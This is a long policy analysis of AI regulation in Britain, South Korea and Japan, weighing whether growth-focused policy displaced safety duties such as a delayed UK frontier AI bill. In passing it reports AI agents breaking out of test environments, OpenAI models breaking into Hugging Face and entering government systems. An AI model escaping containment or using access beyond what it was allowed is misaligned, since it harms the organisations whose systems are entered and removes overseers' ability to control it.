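Regulators have no legal duty to consider the white paper's five AI principles, but since 2017 the Deregulation Act 2015 has required many of them to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. This "growth duty" is a mild form of dual mandate, because a regulator only has to consider growth, and its duty to protect people comes from its own statute. Even so, a regulator that declines to act on an AI risk can cite the growth duty, while its critics can cite only the white paper's non-statutory principles.

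Ministers want to strengthen the growth duty. In May 2026 they announced a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let them steer how regulators pursue growth and define what growth means in each field (City AM, *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*). The government listed the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, among its examples of regulators the bill would cover. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, doubts that a stronger duty will change regulators' decisions unless other things change too. He may well be right, since a duty to have regard to something is easy to satisfy on paper. If so, the public also lost less safety when the government postponed the duty on AI principles.

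Governments can influence regulators more directly through appointments. In January 2025 the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Ministers had been pressing regulators for ideas to raise growth, and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction.

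The CMA enforces competition and consumer law, and in 2023 it reviewed the market for foundation models. Changing its chair did not alter any safety requirement. Ministers appointed Gurr, so Gurr's past at Amazon is not evidence that the company captured the regulator. But other regulators could see that a chair might lose the post for not appearing committed enough to growth. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that a Competition Reform Bill, also announced in May 2026, is meant to protect the CMA's independence while making its investigations faster and less burdensome for business.

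### The AI Growth Lab

The government's most ambitious proposal is to suspend rules. In October 2025 it asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", a sandbox in which companies could try out AI products that current regulation hinders. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) promised "targeted regulatory modifications under robust safeguards". A trial would run roughly as follows:

1. A company identifies a legal rule that blocks its product and applies to join.
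2. If the government approves, it temporarily changes the rule or suspends it for that trial.
3. The company sells or uses the product in the real market under supervision.
4. If the trial shows that the product is safe and effective, ministers can make the change permanent.

The law firm Wiggin explains that permanent changes could come through secondary legislation. Ministers write this under an existing act, and Parliament can reject it but seldom amends it. The act would limit what the Lab could change, and those limits will largely decide how much protection is at risk. If they shield the Equality Act but not data protection law, for example, a hiring company could ask for relief from the duty to offer a human reviewer.

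The Lab cannot suspend statutes until Parliament passes an act allowing it. On 26 March 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it intended to bring forward legislation, according to Westminster Brief. The sandbox powers are now planned for the Regulating for Growth Bill. In July the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) still described them as powers that ministers "will seek".

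Supervised trials have a real advantage over the way governments usually loosen rules, because officials collect evidence first. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the Lab a means of "dynamic, evidence-led regulatory reform" in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The evidence will be much better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations, and a trial covers 1,000. The chance that the trial finds nothing wrong is

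0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90, or 90 per cent.

A trial would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of the fault appearing even once. A short trial could therefore miss the fault and still be used to justify permanently removing a rule meant to prevent it. Trials of hiring software are more informative if somebody compares the results for different groups, because bias affects many applicants at once.

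### The gaps that a parliamentary committee found

Three years after the white paper, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined whether existing law was enough. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee heard of AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and of software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and left people without redress.

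*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary, identifies gaps that closely match the hiring example. The law applies mainly when someone puts a system to use, so it burdens users more than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one they consider too dangerous. People often don't know that AI influenced a decision about them, and can't easily challenge it if they do. The committee also found that large developers pass liability on to customers who are less able to find faults.

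Money is another problem. At least 13 regulators have a role in AI, and Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that witnesses from the regulators asked the committee for more funding and closer cooperation. Regulators stand to gain from more funding, but their complaint matches what respondents told the government in 2023.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the committee's 20 recommendations. The committee wanted an AI law with heavier duties for riskier systems, checks by everyone in the supply chain, and advance approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The law would ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions. A single independent regulator would oversee AI and punish breaches. The committee also wanted to strengthen the rules on automated decisions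 that Parliament had just loosened, and warned that merely having a person in the process does not make human oversight meaningful.

The committee gave some weight to growth. It wanted lighter duties for low-risk systems and no unjustified burdens on business. But its remit is human rights, so it was unlikely to weigh the cost of a new regulator as heavily as the business department would.

The government had until 14 November to reply but had not done so by 1 December, when campaign groups published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In March, a minister had said that Britain already met its human rights obligations through laws such as the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). That does not address the committee's complaint, which was that people cannot use the rights they have on paper. On 6 December the business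 secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could leave the country without access to new models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

### Crowded out, or never put in place

Britain never had most of the safety duties it lacks, so the white paper could not have crowded them out. The government made its motive unusually clear by saying that new legal requirements might hold back innovation. But the four-step test begins with an earlier text, and no British law or bill had required bias testing or approval before sale.

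The postponed duty on regulators comes closer to a case of pro-industry policy crowding out a safety requirement. The government proposed the duty in the white paper and most respondents supported it, but ministers delayed it, partly out of concern for innovation. They wrote to regulators asking for their plans instead, which was a weaker measure. Little was lost, however, because the duty would have bound regulators and not companies, and regulators could have considered the principles and then done nothing.

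The loosened rule on automated decisions is the best British case of crowding out. The government promoted the 2025 act partly as a boost to the economy, and the rule it loosened was binding law, not a draft that might have been inflated. The crowding out is only partial because applicants keep the right to an explanation and a human reviewer. Those rights help people who notice a problem and complain, whereas the old rule also restricted what employers could do to everyone else.

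For now, rejected job applicants in the EU, as in Britain, rely mainly on general discrimination and data protection law, because the AI Act's duties for hiring software do not start until December 2027. But EU law already bans most software that infers workers' emotions, and it keeps the stricter rule on automated decisions that Britain has relaxed.

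## Britain's frontier AI bill: promised in 2024 and still not introduced

Labour kept the white paper's reliance on existing regulators for most uses of AI. But its 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Ministers were mainly concerned about catastrophic harms, such as a model that helps someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. By early December 2026 they had not introduced a bill.

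### A narrow bill

The government repeated the pledge in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its legislative programme. But it listed no AI bill, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*. In October a minister promised that a "full public consultation" would begin "shortly", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, set out the bill's contents on 6 November at a Financial Times conference. He said Britain's voluntary agreement with developers on testing was "working, it's a good code", according to the newspaper's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill, due within a year, would make such agreements legally binding. It would also turn the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, into an arm's-length body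 with more independence from ministers. Kyle promised technology companies that the bill would not grow into a "Christmas tree bill", according to Computing.

The bill would have been lenient as well as short. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that Kyle assured lawmakers that developers would not face tougher testing conditions once the code became law. The gain for safety would have been that companies could no longer opt out.

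At this stage, the government did not treat safety and growth as competing aims. Ministers justified the bill partly by arguing that safety rules encourage AI adoption. In a Lords debate on large language models on 21 November, a minister called trust "a prerequisite for adopting AI" (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise described a bill meant to address public safety while supporting the growth agenda.

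### The postponements

| Date | What happened to the bill | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Expected before Christmas 2024, now summer 2025 at the earliest | Alignment with the Trump administration; fear of losing American investment |
| June 2025 | Delayed by at least another year | Ministers wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright |
| November 2025 | Minister declined to settle its nature or timing | Talks on copyright were unfinished |
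| September 2026 | AI minister saw no case for a bill "for the sake of doing a bill" | Existing law and a lack of data centres |
| 30 November 2026 | Prime minister put international principles first, for agreement in 2027 | Development of AI is global |
| 6 December 2026 | Business secretary opposed a legal duty to test | Britain might lose access to the newest models |

The first delay followed several decisions that favoured growth. On 13 January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for the government. Starmer agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations, including more computing power, faster adoption of AI, and "AI growth zones" where data centres get quicker planning permission and power connections. Clifford described Britain's light regulation as one of the country's advantages,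 though the plan also backed the Institute.

In 2026 Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford took the job more than a year after the plan, so it is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan.

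On 11 February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign a closing statement that about 60 countries supported at an AI summit in Paris. British officials complained that the statement was vague on global governance and had too little on national security. They denied that Britain was following the United States. Vice-President JD Vance had called in a speech there for an international approach that would "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it".

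Three days later Kyle renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute had no power to impose duties, so the change did not remove a safety requirement. But the government's best-qualified testers would study fewer kinds of harm, and their tests for risks such as bioweapons would not protect job applicants from biased decisions.

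The delay became public later that month. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites three Labour sources for the new date and reports that ministers were wary of steps that might discourage investment, particularly by American companies. According to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that the purpose of the delay was to please the Trump administration. The two reports probably come from the same conversations, so they amount to a single piece of anonymous evidence.

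Britain's growth policy makes the reported motive plausible. When France opposed EU rules for foundation models, it had a leading AI company of its own to protect. Britain's best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and ministers have mostly courted foreign investment. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) hearing that Britain was putting most of its effort into getting businesses and public services to use AI, and was not spending heavily on its own frontier language model. Narayan had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips and credited the growth zones with more than £28 billion of private investment. A law on frontier models would therefore have applied mainly to American companies, whose chips, models and money the plan needed.

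### Copyright as a rival explanation

The dispute over copyright began separately. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. In the spring of 2025 peers repeatedly tried to amend a data bill to protect them. That June the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright, the kind of bill he had promised companies he would avoid.

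Copyright explains part of the delay. After the fight over the data bill, ministers could expect peers to attach copyright amendments to any AI bill, however short. A minister told the Lords on 17 November 2025 that it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing of legislation" before talks with both sides ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). A parliamentary group on the subject was due to hold its first meeting the next day, a year after Kyle's promise.

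However, the copyright dispute is a poor explanation for the delay in February 2025. The reported reasons then were American politics and investment, and the wider bill was still months away. A duty to submit a model for testing also doesn't depend on who owns the training data. Ministers chose to join the two subjects, which made a fairly simple measure wait for one of the hardest disputes in British technology policy. It is not known whether they did this to gain time or because they feared the amendments.

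### What the Institute can and cannot do

Rishi Sunak's government founded the Institute in 2023. Its main job is to test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, by agreement with the developers. Two OpenAI tools recently broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic on its Mythos model, Westminster Brief reports.

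In May 2024 the Commons science committee found that the voluntary system had not given the Institute access to some developers' models, although companies had agreed to provide it at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier (described by Rowe in *MPs on AI*). The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

In September 2026 Anthropic bypassed the Institute for the first time, launching Claude Mythos 5.1 without handing it over for testing, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to withhold new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). This may not be entirely the companies' choice. At the July hearing Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, said that the United States had recently delayed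 British access to some advanced models.

Without a law, the Institute cannot require a company to hand over a model or report an accident. If its testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, the company decides. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting duties applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but the team would help only after an incident had begun. The nearest thing to new legal powers is the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. According to Rough, ministers had not used these powers by mid-October.

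The first postponement is therefore probably a case of crowding out. China's missing AI law did not qualify because the government had never said what duties it would contain, but British ministers had named the duty, and it was meant to prevent exactly what happened in September. Nothing of similar effect replaced it. However, no text of the bill exists for comparison, and the evidence of motive during the decisive months comes from anonymous sources. A British law also could not have overruled the American government if it was blocking access. It could only have kept an untested model off the British market.

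### *Guardrails for growth*

On 13 October 2026 the Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It then heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the Institute and senior officials, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk have provisions that correspond to most of these gaps.

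| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU counterpart |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds | The code of practice names four risks; developers set their own thresholds |
| Power to get access to models | The Commission can require access, including source code |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use before release | Uncertain, because the Act generally exempts research and testing |
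| Safety evidence before release | Testing, and a report on the model under the code |
| Reporting of incidents | Required for serious incidents |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published model weights | No separate rule, but open models have the same safety duties |
| Liability and redress | General liability law |
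| Protection for whistleblowers | The EU's whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |

The committee thought that closing all ten gaps would take more than one statute. It proposed combining laws on known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights and remedies for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. That package goes far beyond Kyle's bill, which would have dealt mainly with access and perhaps some of the evidence before release.

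The committee's economic case rests on trust. It cites estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade. From these it derives an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The figure uses the top of the range, and the arithmetic is roughly:

£2.9 trillion × (1.013^10 − 1) ≈ £400 billion.

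At the bottom of the range, the same calculation gives about £120 billion. Both figures estimate the value of using AI, not what a safety law would add. The committee argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents, such as agents breaking out of test environments and entering government systems, have damaged that trust. This is reasonable, but the committee's opening case includes no estimate of how many businesses are holding back because there is no law. The committee also argues that Britain could export AI testing and assurance, which is a more concrete benefit but probably a much smaller one.

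The committee also concedes the main difficulty, which is that most of the companies building the most capable models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. That would work for a company with British customers, but much less well for a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

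### The government's case

Narayan told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that he accepts that trust and adoption go together, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, but he disputes that a new law is needed. In a letter of 23 September to Byrne, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was more dismissive at Labour's conference soon afterwards, saying he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

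*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law" on copyright. A developer may train on licensed material or its own, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit, not prosecution. The copyright argument also fails because it concerns models trained in Britain, while Labour's pledge was aimed at companies that mostly train theirs abroad. A company can train a model in California and offer it to British users without facing any of the obstacles that Narayan listed. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

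Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds raised the more serious objection on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Reynolds thought a compulsory test before release would be counter-productive, since companies might keep their best models out of Britain. Officials also fear that the Institute would lose its early access to American models if the government created a regulator, according to the Guardian report that Constantin cites.

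The EU's experience counts against this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice and accept legal duties there. But the EU has several times as many customers as Britain, and a company might give up the smaller market more readily. The Institute did not obtain Mythos 5.1 through goodwill, even without a law. Anthropic now favours some legislation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

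The concern about access is partly about safety, because the Institute cannot study models it never sees, and partly economic, because British businesses want to use the models. Reynolds's remarks do not show how much each reason mattered, so they are weaker evidence of crowding out than an open appeal to investment would be.

The change of prime minister in July 2026 is a partial test of the growth explanation. Andy Burnham put less emphasis on AI as a source of growth than Starmer had, according to Ball (2026) in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, but the bill still did not appear. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Burnham to back a different bill, by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, that would ban the development and use of superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026)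 in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Growth policy may have stopped the original bill, but it does not fully explain the bill's absence in 2026, when dependence on American models and a preference for diplomacy mattered more.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his alternative on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. He quoted a letter from the Institute, whose staff believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026) published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

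Burnham wants other governments to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
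- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third closely match gaps that the business committee wanted Parliament to close by law. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluation by the Institute, but imposed no duty on them. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is fifty times what ministers gave regulators for AI skills in 2024, though it covers much more than testing.

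There is a good case for starting with diplomacy, because binding global rules would cover models that a British law can't, and developers couldn't avoid them by leaving one market. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and an agreement that satisfies both may be no more binding than the promises companies made at Bletchley Park. Britain could also have legislated for testing while it negotiated, as the EU did. Waiting for the Compact delays any British duty until 2027 at the earliest, two years after the date Kyle gave.

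Burnham's third guardrail ran into difficulty within the week. METR, an independent AI evaluator, had used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence before publication, and Byrne asked to see it. On 4 December the company's head of UK and Ireland refused, because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

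## South Korea and Japan: promotion and safety in one statute

While Britain postponed its frontier bill, South Korea and Japan passed national AI laws meant to strengthen domestic industry. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also imposes binding duties on companies. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes almost none and has no penalties, although members of the ruling party had proposed binding duties and penalties a year earlier.

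### The principle that Korea dropped

"Allow first, regulate later" means a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, and the state writes rules once problems appear. The Korean government based its planned AI reforms on this idea in December 2019, and the Ministry of Science and ICT then tried to write it into law. On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a merged bill (Sangchul Park, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, 2026). Park himself, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the EU and later helped shape the government's plan for amending the Act.

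APC, an international network of digital rights groups, found that the 2023 bill contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control the risks of AI, and no remedies for people harmed. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the bill created a special class for AI used in areas critical to life and safety. Both descriptions may be right if the bill attached no enforceable duties to that class.

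In March 2023, civil groups held an emergency press conference against a bill "focused solely on promoting the AI industry". That August, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended deleting the principle and introducing an assessment of AI's impact on human rights. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The next Assembly merged 19 new bills, removed the principle during review, and passed the Act on 26 December 2024.

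The commission got the deletion it wanted, but companies need only "endeavor" to carry out its impact assessment. Civil groups had also wanted the law to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does, and APC criticised the final Act for containing no such bans. Even so, the Act has many more safety requirements than the 2023 bill had, which on paper is the opposite of crowding out.

### What the Act requires

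The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems. The Act's definition, in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, transport and school assessment. Companies must check for themselves whether a system qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm.

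| Article | Systems or companies covered | Duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | High-impact and generative AI | Tell users in advance that they are using AI; label generated output | Fine for missing notice; order to correct missing labels |
| 32 | Systems above the compute threshold | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to accidents; send the results to the ministry | Order, then a fine for disobeying it |
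| 34 | High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records | Order, then a fine for disobeying it |
| 35 | High-impact AI | Try to assess effects on fundamental rights before supply | None |
| 36 | Large foreign companies | Appoint a representative in Korea | Fine |

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. A foreign company must appoint a representative if, among other grounds, its AI business had a turnover of at least 10 billion won in the previous year. The maximum fine is 0.3 per cent of that threshold, and would be negligible for a company like Google. An order to suspend a service would harm such a company far more.

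Article 32 is the part of the Act aimed at frontier AI. It applies only to systems that meet all three tests in the enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details. A system must have been trained using at least 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's figure), use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

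Park writes that no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026, and that only a few American ones probably had. The frontier duties therefore did not apply to Korean developers such as Naver. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because nearly every foreign developer fell below the threshold too, and a Californian bill that partly inspired Article 32 had already used the same figure.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that computing power is a poor predictor of risk. The think tank would drop the threshold and have Korea's AI Safety Institute test deployed systems in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. It also wants measurable results in place of the paperwork for high-impact AI. Testing after release would give inspectors better evidence about a lending program that misjudges applicants. But it would be a poor replacement for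 Article 32, because by then a dangerous model may already have caused harm or been copied.

### Counting the articles

The chapter on developing AI and fostering its industry has 17 articles, by a rough count from the list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). They cover matters such as start-ups, data centres, training data and overseas expansion, and Article 37 adds money for promotion. Only six articles, 31 to 36, put duties on operators. Three of the promotional articles (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3) are numbered as later insertions, whereas the chapter on ethics and trust has gained none.

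A count like this is a poor measure of the provisions' force, since one article on risk management could matter more than ten on subsidies. But it is consistent with a January 2026 press release, quoted by Park, in which the ministry said the Act "focuses on industry promotion" and follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation".

The same ministry promotes AI and enforces the Act's duties. The side of the ministry that regulates telecommunications handles its AI policy. A presidential body sits above the ministry. The Act first named this body the National Artificial Intelligence Committee and now names it the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets the new name as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

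### How the ministry narrowed the duties

In April 2025 fourteen lawmakers proposed suspending the Act's regulatory duties for three years. The Human Rights Commission asked parliament for "careful consideration", according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025), and the bill failed in committee. The ministry also refused to suspend the duties, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. But it narrowed them through guidelines, and the effect is easiest to follow in hiring. Park's example has four parties:

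1. A developer makes software that selects job applicants.
2. A start-up resells the software without changing it.
3. An employer buys it and uses it to recruit.
4. A person applies for a job and the software rejects the application.

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer and the employer have duties that protect the applicant. The Korean Act protects "users", and under the ministry's guidelines the user is the employer. The developer and the start-up must therefore protect the employer, which can usually protect itself by contract and has no duties of its own under the Act. The Act's only protection for the applicant is the assessment, which is optional. The guidelines do recommend some attention to people like the applicant, and Park thinks a court might well reject the ministry's reading, because the phrase "AI use business operator" fits an employer better than a reseller.

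The guidelines also cover hiring software only when it is fully automated, although the Act's definition does not require this. The definition covers judgements or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". An employer whose manager glances at each ranking before approving it could therefore fall outside the rules. Officials said that few uses other than the most autonomous self-driving cars currently count as high-impact.

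This is Korea's clearest case of crowding out. To spare industry, officials narrowed a binding law that covered these systems, and the remaining protections are uneven. Makers of medical software, nuclear plants and self-driving cars must still obey their sector's safety laws. For applicants, Yang Seung-yeop 양승엽 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, points to rights in Korea's privacy law, but those rights also apply only to fully automated decisions, so they leave the same gap.

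In a *Korea CSO Joint Statement*, civil society groups protested that the Act was biased toward industry and urged the government to accept the Human Rights Commission's December 2025 proposals for improving the draft decree. Ministers left the draft largely unchanged. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* criticizes officials for not consulting the commission on how to assess effects on basic rights, even though the commission had proposed these assessments.

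### The grace period and the first months

For at least a year, the ministry is generally not imposing fines or opening investigations, except in cases of serious harm, which Digital Today lists as deaths, human rights violations and national damage. IAPP quotes ministry documents stating that the measure should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", which parliament had declined to grant.

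With fines this low, the pause in investigations matters more than the pause in fines. An inspector who opens a case only after somebody dies cannot find out beforehand whether a company has a working risk plan. Companies did need time to prepare, because the ministry issued the final decree only the day before the Act took effect and the guidelines on the day itself. That justifies a few months of leniency, but it is a weaker reason for a full year. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that officials have said they may extend the period depending on international standards and market conditions. The grace period crowds out enforcement while it lasts, but companies' duties under the Act still apply.

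Early enforcement has therefore consisted of advice. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency, describes a help desk run through Korea's software industry association. Further amendments that took effect on 21 July direct public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provide support for people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, one of the companies that gain from light enforcement, praised the emphasis on guidance as a model for other countries, according to Sim 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*.

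Between 22 June and 3 August, lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act. Of the eight that Ahn 안 (2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, five would add protections. One would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security, another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do, and a third would treat software that assigns work to employees as high-impact. Two others would help industry, one by exempting simple photo edits from labelling and the other by confirming that developers may train on non-personal data.

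The government has also admitted that the Act protects the wrong people. In its AI action plan, final since February 2026, it instructs the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" in the Act and to divide duties properly among developers, distributors and the companies that use AI. The ministry must also lighten some burdens, partly by excluding general-purpose models from the high-impact rules. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, still complained that companies couldn't tell who had which duty, and that the law offered too little redress when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident (Kim 김 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

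### Japan's outline and Japan's law

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that Japan's government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation early in 2024. That February a working group in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline for a law on "responsible AI". The government would have designated the developers of the largest foundation models and required them to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft and report on their compliance. Officials could have inspected these companies, and those that disobeyed would have faced penalties.

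The cabinet submitted a very different bill on 28 February 2025, and parliament approved it on 28 May. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles and none of the outline's duties or penalties. Article 7 covers companies, which should "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and must cooperate with government measures. A company that refuses to cooperate breaks the law but faces no legal consequence.

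Two articles deal mainly with harm. Under Article 13 the government issues guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16 it studies trends in AI, analyses cases in which misuse has violated people's rights, and then gives guidance, advice and information to companies and others. Neither article lets it demand documents, enter premises or stop a product. Giving "information" might include publishing the name of a company that ignores advice, but the article doesn't mention this. The AI headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, may ask private companies for help when it is "particularly necessary", but they may decline without penalty.

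Ministers have tried persuasion in at least two cases. In October 2025 the minister for AI, Minoru Kiuchi, said the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after its video app Sora 2 produced clips resembling Japanese anime. In January 2026 his successor, Kimi Onoda, said the government had asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. The Act provides a legal framework for such requests, but ministers could have made both without it.

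### The argument that existing laws suffice

The bill built on the work of a government study group, which argued in its interim report of February 2025 that Japan should rely first on existing laws and companies' own efforts, and regulate only where those efforts could not be expected to work. The dangers listed in Article 3 of the Act fit this reasoning. They are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and Japan already has laws against all three.

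The argument is fairly good for harms of that kind, since fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal used a chatbot. It works less well against the duties in the 2024 outline, because criminal law punishes a person who builds a weapon with a model's help but doesn't make the developer test the model before release. For that, the study group relied on companies' voluntary efforts, and Article 16 gives the government no way to check whether a company has made any.

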